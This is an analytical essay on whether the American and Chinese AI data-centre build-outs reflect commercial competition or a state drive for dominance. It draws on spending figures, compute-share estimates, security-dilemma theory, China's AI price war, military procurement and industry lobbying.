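# Telling commercial AI investment apart from a state drive for dominance

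## What is being built, and why its purpose is in doubt

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, with their own cooling and a large power supply. The processing capacity of those chips is called compute. Companies in the United States now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the AI build-out, meaning the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity. China is building too, under a state plan, though private firms also supply and use the capacity. Each government wants to know what the other country's data centres are for.

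It is hard to tell what a data center is for from the outside, because the same AI chips can rank advertisements in the morning and sort satellite photographs for an air force in the afternoon without any change to the hardware. A foreign government has to judge mostly from construction, power lines and press releases. It may be looking at ordinary business, a national bid for lasting superiority, or something it cannot safely assign to either. It may miss a rival's rise if it wrongly assumes business, or start a conflict over commercial cloud services if it wrongly assumes a bid for superiority.

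Official language is a poor guide to whether AI investment is commercial or part of a state drive for dominance. S&P Global, a financial information company, quotes two government texts from the summer of 2025. In America's AI Action Plan, President Trump wrote of a need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", although private companies do most of the building there. The Chinese State Council used more commercial language in its state plan, looking forward to "a revolutionary leap in productivity". Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of the industry's spending, records that Amazon, the largest single spender, justifies its outlay to investors by demand for its cloud business, which it thinks could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. All of these statements could be true, since a company can build for profit what a president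 wants for dominance.

### The three build-outs

Most of the American money comes from the hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. Some analysts add Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle rent compute to customers, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The four largest hyperscalers also train and run their own models, and Alphabet and Meta use AI to improve older products such as search and ad selection. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, has good estimates of who owns the chips but calls it "quite unclear" which of these uses takes the most compute.

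OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, announced the Stargate data-centre programme in January 2025, with a target of $500 billion. It combines capital from several partners to meet the needs of one AI developer. Other companies also share the cost of large sites with outsiders. Meta, according to Fitzgerald, owns only 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the facilities. Stargate is awkward for a foreign analyst to interpret because companies promised the money but announced the programme at the White House.

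China's national computing network is a plan to link public and private data centres across the country into one scheduled supply of compute. In April 2026 the leadership placed it among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids and logistics, according to *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The state plans the network, but the companies that use it are often private. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap and the air is cold, and the network's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users.

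### How large, and in whose hands

The four largest American spenders had over $210 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Fitzgerald counts $78.7 billion for Amazon, $51.4 billion for Alphabet and $34.9 billion for Meta, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives $45.2 billion for Microsoft. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January.

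Xinhua reported 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity for China in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American one measures spending over three months or a year, while the Chinese one measures equipment in place on a given date. Some of the American money also goes to things other than compute. Amazon's total includes its retail business, and only $51.1 billion of the quarter's spending, about 65 percent, went into its cloud division. Alphabet spends roughly a third of its technical budget on data centres and the rest on servers and networking equipment. Some of the money builds data centres abroad. Where outside investors own most of a site, as with Meta's in Louisiana and Texas, much of the cost may never appear in the tenant's capital expenditure.

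The Chinese figure is also incomplete, because Xinhua does not state which numerical precision it assumes. A chip performs more calculations per second when it uses fewer binary digits for each number. Nvidia's H100, the field's usual yardstick, can do roughly one quadrillion (a million billion) operations per second with 16-bit numbers and two quadrillion with 8-bit numbers. China's 2,185 EFLOPS would therefore match about 2.2 million H100s if the figure assumes 16-bit numbers, and about 1.1 million if it assumes 8-bit numbers. Either way, it is a theoretical peak and does not measure how many of the chips are in use.

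To compare countries, Epoch AI converts their AI chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each type of chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of such chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on 27 October 2026, mainly from customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan on the same data, put the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

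The size of the gap depends a good deal on the measure. China's share rises to about 18 percent in 何's report when chips are counted regardless of speed, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker models. S&P Global puts the United States at 39 percent and China at 22 percent when the measure is electrical power available to computing equipment in data centres of every kind. A planner in Beijing can reasonably be alarmed by the seven-to-one gap in AI performance, while a planner in Washington can reasonably be alarmed that a rival has more than half as much power available and room to install better chips if it can get them.

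The imbalance is greatest among the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported more than 60 giant AI data centres in operation or under construction worldwide in July 2026, only three of them in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

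All of the Chinese estimates are less certain than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI data on verified computing clusters up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would make up about a third of the country's compute. An older Epoch AI measure gave China 15 percent of the performance of the world's chip clusters in May 2025. The difference between that figure and the newer 10 percent is not evidence of a decline, because the older measure covers clusters that researchers could identify and the newer one is based on tracking chips through customs.

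Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure is close to the American share of 72 percent only by coincidence, because the American share counts chips by location and American companies own chips in many countries. All five companies have private shareholders, so at least 71 percent of the world's AI compute is in private hands. Epoch does not divide the remaining 29 percent into public and private. Its category for China covers chips sold to companies based there, which does not imply ownership by the Chinese government, according to the dataset's notes. The data therefore lack a private share for China comparable to the American one, the figure a suspicious American official would most want.

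Even a complete register of owners would not settle whether the build-out is commercial investment or a state drive for dominance. In *AI supply chain country report*, a comparison of 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov (2026) caution that neither a company's headquarters nor the place where it operates is enough to establish government control. The available evidence on use leans towards commerce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes the build-out to the hyperscalers' expansion and to steady demand for training and running advanced models, and Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. But this evidence covers only what the chips do now, and the same chips could do other work next year.

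### Why the doubt is dangerous

Steps that a state takes only to protect itself can make other states less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Suppose a trading country doubles its navy to protect its merchant ships. Warships that can escort a convoy can also blockade a port, so a neighbouring country builds warships too, and both end up poorer and no safer. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the standard account, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. When attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, even a state that wants only to be left alone has strong reasons to arm early.

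Writing on compute is already open to conflicting interpretations. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Readers in Washington can take this as prudent advice about defence, while readers in Beijing could easily take it as a plan for dominance.

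Compute is also dual use, serving both civilian and military purposes. A rocket that launches weather satellites can similarly be modified to carry a warhead. In AI, some of the same companies also supply both civilian and military customers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the US government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. Even at that ceiling, the four awards together would come to less than one day of the big four's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Military customers are plainly not paying for these data centres, at least not through contracts like these. The size of the awards does not show whether the military could use them.

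Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell one use of a capability from another. Jervis had defence and attack in mind, but with data centres the difficulty is telling civilian from military use, or commercial from strategic. Dual-use technologies can still be distinguishable. Space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, but a satellite camera can tell a missile in a hardened silo from a rocket on a civilian launch pad. A lorry depot is harder to classify, since the lorries may be waiting for supermarket deliveries or for an army's supplies. An AI data centre is more like the depot, and the work inside it can change without any visible change outside.

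At the extreme, rivals fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Most large leads fall well short of this. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it could not keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe, and the monopoly ended with the first Soviet test. A decisive advantage would require something like a reliable way to disable every rival's nuclear forces and stop the rivals from rebuilding them.

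Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such a capability possible. Its holder would have to push the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. They worry that a government may take preventive action because it believes such a capability threatens its survival, even if the capability will never exist. The scholars they cite still disagree about how likely a preventive war over AI is.

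Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. A government that waits a year for better evidence before judging what this capacity is for will have a much larger stock of compute to judge.

There are three competing views of the build-out. The first is that companies are racing each other for customers and revenue, while governments encourage, help or hinder them. The second is that states are racing each other through their companies, so investment that is commercial in form serves a national purpose. The third is that motive matters less than what a state could take over, because a government in a crisis could use privately owned compute for its own ends, whatever the builders had intended.

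The first two views disagree largely about who pays for the data centres, who decides where and how fast to build them, and who bears the loss if demand disappoints. Those facts matter less on the third view, which depends on how quickly a government could redirect the chips and how much of the change an outsider would notice. The views also differ on how rivals have interpreted the construction so far, whether Washington or Beijing could disown it in a way the other would believe, and whether either could hold it back if it wanted to.

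## The view that companies are racing each other, not states

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the United States and China are both trying to win an AI race. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) is about the supposed race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, which would far surpass people. He writes that the story of two states racing for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The race he does see "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". He concludes that the story of a race between states "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted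 in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore has to show both that China is not racing and that Americans have their own reasons for saying it is. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke addressed the first point in an article for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced that AGI is close, and regard today's methods as a promising step that will probably prove inadequate. The leadership has not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. They say Beijing wants economic growth from companies of all sizes adopting AI.

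Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds evidence from Chinese planning documents. Its author, Yi-Ling Liu, based much of it on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper about technology companies as power brokers that Liu wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than an endpoint. Chinese developers also have far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

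The documents are better evidence than the spending. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scale. A lab in that position would spend little whether or not it wanted AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want it. If chips became easier to get, Chinese spending could rise sharply even if nobody in Beijing had changed their goals.

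Transformer also argues that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. The national computing network qualifies this claim somewhat. Linking scattered data centres into one schedule could give the state more say over where compute goes, though it is far from building a single cluster large enough to train a leading model.

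A bigger gap in the argument is that a government can want lasting superiority in AI without expecting superintelligence, for instance through better factories, better weapons, or a world that depends on its chips and software. China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which did not depend on AGI. Evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence therefore does not rule out a slower, more ordinary contest between states. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races under way, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physical limits. Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is compatible with that picture, but his stronger claim, that the race between states is a fiction, contradicts it.

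Rendall and colleagues are closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public", and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also consider the behavior of the US government, which has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the next few years of computing would decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its only serious rival buy the means to compete.

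### Why companies would spend this much anyway

The first view also requires a commercial motive strong enough to explain spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year without a government behind it. For example, when customers want more compute than a cloud provider has, the provider loses revenue on every order it turns away. It cannot catch up quickly, because a data centre needs land, a grid connection and chips ordered well in advance, so it has to build now for the demand it expects in a few years.

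Large customers often sign contracts for several years of capacity. A provider's backlog is the part it has not yet delivered, and it earns that money only as it supplies the compute. A large backlog therefore gives the provider a reason to build and helps persuade lenders to fund the construction. But the backlog is less secure than its total suggests if it depends on two or three young AI developers that have promised to spend far more than they earn.

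Fear of rivals can push spending beyond what signed contracts would justify, since a customer that has moved its data and software to a competitor is expensive to win back. Suppose a provider would waste $1 billion on a site that stood empty, but would lose $3 billion in future profit if customers came and it had no room for them. Building pays as long as the chance of those customers coming is better than one in four, so a sensible company will build sites that it thinks will probably not be needed. If several providers reason this way about the same customers, together they will build more than those customers can use. This is much like a security dilemma, with market share in place of national safety. A foreign analyst who sees companies building faster than present demand requires could easily mistake it for mobilisation.

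Shareholders are the main check on company spending. When investors doubt that the spending will pay off, they sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise capital and reward staff with shares. This offers a rough test of the commercial view. If companies cut their plans when investors punish them, that is good evidence that they are building for profit. If spending kept rising through a long investor revolt, there would have to be another explanation. The test is imperfect because the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with extra votes and can overrule other investors for a long time.

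The figures so far fit the commercial account but do not settle the matter. The four largest American spenders raised their combined plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and the autumn, as companies would if they were responding to orders and to each other. Government purchases are small by comparison. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts private American investment in AI at almost $300 billion in 2025 and direct federal contracts for AI at just over $7 billion in 2026. Although these figures cover different years, the ratio is about forty to one, so the government can hardly be the customer that keeps the industry going. It may still help in ways that do not appear in contracts, such as by relaxing regulation.

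### The price war inside China

If the race is between companies, Chinese firms should be competing with each other too. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes a market of 5,100 AI firms where competition is so destructive that Chinese commentators call it *neijuan*, or involution. The account is more persuasive because Lin, a former CIA analyst, now works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

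In May 2024 ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent for business customers. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and many mid-sized developers could not keep up. After a cut of that size, a company needs a hundred times as much usage to earn the same revenue. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent price cut for its V4-Pro model, and Lin expects competitors to retaliate. Cheap models also create demand for compute, because people use them far more when they are nearly free.

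The companies also compete for researchers. China's leading AI developers are all within a two-hour flight of one another, and firms including ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to hire people away from rivals. Provincial governments add to the rivalry by funding competing local champions.

Lin sees open-weight release as another product of this pressure. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. This suits a company that is short of chips, because the model can spread without the company serving every request itself. In a study that Lin cites, Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1 percent of global model downloads, passing the American share, at 15.9 percent, for the first time. Lin attributes this to the struggle for survival at home and not to any government mandate. The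 download figures cannot confirm that explanation, and The Wire China reports that the government has championed open-source AI at home and abroad. Since commercial need and official encouragement both favour open release, it is weak evidence for either.

The price war is stronger evidence, because Beijing has tried to stop it, which a state would not usually do if the price war were part of its own plan. In 2025 the government began a campaign against involution, calling on industries from electric cars to AI to compete on quality instead of price. But fierce competition can exist alongside heavy state support, and even result from it. Lin points out that Beijing helped create the conditions for enormous overcapacity in batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles, and then spent years trying to undo it.

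Lin does not go as far as Ó hÉigeartaigh. Lin writes that China's rise in AI is "driven as much by market forces as by state direction", and the state tends to bring successful companies under its influence. By June 2026 DeepSeek, which had once avoided outside capital, was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, the first time China had used its foreign-investment review to reverse a completed deal. Lin's evidence is also mostly about companies that develop models. These companies may compete ruthlessly while using data centres whose location and power supply someone else has planned.

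### The state as investor, regulator and customer

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined how the state deals with private AI companies. They read company constitutions, procurement contracts and regulations, supplemented these with press and academic sources, and used individual companies as case studies. They also compiled by hand a table of the state's shareholdings in 15 "AI National Champions" as of December 2024. The government designated these companies between 2017 and 2019 to lead particular fields, such as autonomous vehicles for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent.

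The state's average stake was 6.17 percent, and ten of the fifteen companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, had no state equity. The average falls to about 3.6 percent without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state held 41.6 percent.

Small stakes can give the state influence over companies. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile holds about 12 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and has agreed not to buy more without the consent of the controlling shareholders. It also has a seat on the board and on a committee that advises on long-term strategy. In other companies, the state holds "golden shares", often about 1 percent of the company, which carry a veto over important decisions. According to Cheng and Lim, the state as a regulator relies heavily on local governments that offer subsidies to companies in line with national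 goals. As a customer, it is less generous than outsiders often assume. Contracts and regulations restrict what companies may do with government data, so many build their products on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead.

This counts against the picture of Chinese AI companies as departments of the state, but the evidence has limits. Cheng and Lim list iFlytek, Ping An and Hikvision in a footnote as controlled by state-backed shareholders, but in the main text they treat the state as a non-controlling shareholder in the first two. Their list also predates the chatbot boom and omits both ByteDance and DeepSeek, the companies behind Lin's two price cuts. Formal ownership also leaves out personal ties. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which all but five of the founders or controllers had formal ties to the party-state.

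Their explanation for the state's small shareholdings is an even bigger problem for the view that companies, not states, are racing. Beijing keeps its shareholdings small partly to let companies move quickly, and partly because companies that look independent attract less scrutiny and fewer sanctions abroad. An American official who knows this has good reason to discount the ownership figures, since the state chose them with foreign governments in mind.

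### Asking for favours in the name of beating China

The main objection to the view that companies are racing each other, not states, comes from American companies' own statements. They regularly ask their government for favours on the ground that America must beat China, and a foreign official who reads those requests could reasonably conclude that the companies consider themselves part of a national effort. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, assembles much of the record in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri calls the reasoning behind the requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules because moving faster than its rival matters more to national security than any risk those rules would reduce.

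Many of the examples date from March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and argued that AI laws passed by individual American states could weaken national security. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that American developers might be forced overseas if the industry's energy needs were not met. Such arguments predate the current boom; Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

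Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, at least one for every policy the company proposed, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

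Defenders of the first view reply that all this shows self-interest, not direction by the state. A company that already served a national programme would have less need to lobby for permits and exemptions. The 2025 submissions also answered a government that had announced dominance as its aim, and a company that wants something from officials has an obvious reason to repeat their language. In 2017, according to reporting that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later judged that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

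The disagreements between companies are even stronger evidence for the reply. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both cite competition with China, and each favors the policy that would help its own business. If a state were directing the industry, it would presumably have settled this argument.

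Chinese executives lobby in a similar way. Cheng and Lim describe how Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to seek rules that favour self-driving cars, in which Baidu has invested heavily. Li argued that such support could strengthen China's leading position in the technology. In 2023 regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI. Lin credits industry pressure for the change, whereas Abiri sees it as a sign that Beijing, too, relaxes regulation to stay in the race. Abiri concedes that the evidence from China is more circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private.

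The reply explains well why companies talk like this, but it is less reassuring to a rival. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who warn about China probably believe what they say, and an executive who sincerely thinks that America must win may build with that aim as well as for profit. Some of them have also moved into government. Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior appointees on AI, was previously a managing director at Scale AI, whose chief executive took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Governments have also acted on the story of a race between states. The Biden administration reportedly built its chip export controls partly to secure a lead over China in AGI, according to The Wire China, and Chinese companies lost access to advanced chips whether or not anyone in Beijing had been racing. Rendall and colleagues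 warn that if the story takes hold, China may feel compelled to join the race. The companies' lobbying would then have helped to start the contest between states that the first view denies.

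## The view that states are racing through their companies

People who hold that states are racing through their companies accept much of the evidence that the companies invest for profit. They argue that a government seeking superiority in AI does not need to own data centres if companies will build them anyway. It can encourage those companies, clear obstacles for them and buy from them. American officials and analysts argue this about China, and Chinese scholars and state media argue it about the United States.

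To show that either state is racing through its companies, there must be evidence that its government wants a lasting lead and that this affects what the companies build. Both governments have given plenty of evidence that they want such a lead, but there is much less evidence that this changes what their companies build.

### Washington's case: what Chinese leaders say they want

American analysts often start with China's 2017 AI plan and its goal of world leadership by 2030. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI was on the agenda from the start. The plan's research topics included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen top leaders, that AI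 was "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo, in Johnson's translation, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

That translation is more menacing than the Chinese. The words 占领先机 mean taking an early opportunity, and nothing in them corresponds to "decisive". Johnson translates the same words elsewhere in the paper as "gaining the upper hand". An American reader could connect the first version with a decisive strategic advantage, which Xi did not mention.

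Johnson's more important argument is that the state and companies divide the labour. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards for testing models. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance "are expected to operationalize breakthroughs at scale". Local governments also contribute. Beijing's city government backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it issued measures to pool compute from several cloud providers and explore "new paths toward AGI". Later that year Inner Mongolia, one of the country's eight data-centre hubs, hosted a contest in general AI applications that drew more than 120 enterprises.

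This is good evidence that Chinese officials at several levels want general AI and will spend public money on it, but weaker evidence that companies build what officials expect of them. Johnson treats a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is "a certainty" as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but Alibaba sells cloud services, which gives its chief executive other reasons to say it. In a footnote, Johnson also quotes the official account of the April 2025 meeting, which calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises". Johnson's claim that the AI+ plan made AGI a national goal is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that the plan never mentions AGI. Johnson relies on the plan's targets for AI agents and large general models, but a government could want those solely for its factories and hospitals.

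The Party's October 2025 proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, added a more alarming phrase, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological breakthroughs. Trivium China's *Beijing vows "extraordinary measures" for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) lists six fields: semiconductors, machine tools, high-tech equipment, critical software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not among them, but the list may be incomplete, because "such as" precedes it in the English text given in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. AI data centres also need semiconductors and software. When the legislature passed the full plan in March 2026, MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported the phrase as a pledge to support Chinese leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

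Trivium China found it unclear what the measures would be, though it expected a much more aggressive push to replace foreign technology. Caixin Global (2025) presents them as a response to American restrictions, which since 2018 have limited China's access to chips, chip-making equipment and machine tools. According to Xinhua's *Chinese sci-tech minister outlines innovation plans for 2026-2030 period* (2025), the science minister, Yin Hejun, also described the aim in defensive terms, as speeding up "self-reliance" and developing new productive forces. The security dilemma applies here too. An American official could accept all of this and still worry, because Washington could no longer slow China down by withholding chips if China stopped needing foreign ones.

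Some versions of Washington's case are too broad to identify a state drive for dominance. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned from the wartime atomic bomb programme to invest in talent and steady research funding, but any country with a good science budget would fit that description.

### What the Chinese military buys

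Military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation, gives Washington a more concrete argument. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. If the policy works as intended, outsiders cannot safely assume that a private Chinese AI company is purely commercial.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined who supplies the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, for products ranging from language models and drones to logistics software. Of the 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, they studied the 338 that had won two or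 more. They sorted these into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

These private vendors made up 243 of the 338 repeat winners and won 764 contracts, about 48 percent of the total. Universities and research institutes won 423, or about 26 percent, and slightly more than half of those went to institutions outside the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the seven universities closest to the military. State-owned firms won roughly 410, an estimate based on the average values that McFaul and colleagues give. But state-owned firms took about 63 percent of the disclosed value, compared with 26 percent for private vendors and 11 percent for research institutions, because their contracts averaged $747,340, more than four times the private average.

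The label "private" also fits some vendors only loosely. The most successful private vendor, iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were behind the group that took it over. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many private vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also had no access to classified contracts, so the true pattern could be quite different.

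Even if the figures were complete, they would not show that the state directs these companies. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion produced the pattern. The almost 3,800 organisations that bid for the contracts had ordinary business reasons to do so. Military work can pay better than the crowded civilian market, and registered suppliers can get subsidies. The 2,090 notices that gave a price also totalled only $535.5 million over two years, too little to pay for a national build-out of data centres.

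The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models shows that military adoption can be misleading evidence of a company's purpose. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* identified dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools based on these models, all from a six-month period in 2025. Private companies won most of the contracts. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an army can use them without the company's help. Military researchers were also divided about the models' value. Some at an artillery academy reported that one model sometimes produced unstable or high-risk tactical advice, including over-aggressive choices of target. If the state had built the model for war, it would be odd for military researchers to find it unsuited to that use.

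### Beijing's case: Stargate and the language of winning

Chinese writers can make a similar case from American sources, with much less translation. In January 2025 President Trump stood with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House as they announced Stargate. The administration's July 2025 action plan is titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

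Trump has since become blunter. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September 2026 he said America was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". At a White House event on 29 September, he said the contest would have only winners and losers, and no second place, according to *特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report from the Russian state agency Sputnik, which has its own interest in the rivalry. The report also said that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had responded to a separate announcement of a channel between the two countries for discussing AI incidents by saying China was willing to talk and cooperate. But in October *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (China News Service, 2026), a commentary from a Chinese state news agency, accused the United States of using AI as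 a strategic tool to maintain global hegemony.

Chinese scholars make this case more carefully. 鲁 and 才 (2025), in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, put national security at the core of Trump's AI policy, alongside minimal regulation, but still see room for the US and China to cooperate on safety. 蔡 and 王 (2026), in *从技术到权力*, describe a shift in American strategy from technology to power. 刘 and 李 (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, write that the Pentagon promotes the fusion of military and civilian industry and technology, which is almost exactly what US officials say about China.

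*美国"星际之门项目"对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (李 and 杨, 2025), a paper on Stargate, takes this view far. It was written at the Chinese Academy of Sciences under a project commissioned by China's science ministry. The paper correctly names Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank as the funders, yet it calls Stargate a long-term strategic plan to secure American leadership. It also says that Stargate gives AI the same priority as defence projects, authorises multi-year government contracts, and limits the board seats that foreign investors may hold.

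Companies have no power to do most of these things, and one of Stargate's partners, MGX, is foreign. The defence-level priority and the multi-year contracts match the congressional commission's recommendation, so 李 and 杨 seem to have merged a proposal to Congress with a private investment programme announced two months later. The mistake affected their recommendation that China borrow the model and combine the resources of government, companies, universities and research institutes. They were advising a Chinese ministry to organise a national effort partly in response to an American one that did not exist in the form they described.

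Chinese observers could make a stronger case for this view after 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Leading technology companies soon adopted the term. 梅 (2026) argues in *从"人工智能"到"超级智能"* that the change marks AI's promotion from an industry to a national strategic project, and that companies and the state are now in a kind of symbiosis. By 梅's account, the administration also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October that reports directly to the president and brings together intelligence, trade and defence officials. 梅 compares it to the leading groups through which the Chinese leadership coordinates its ministries.

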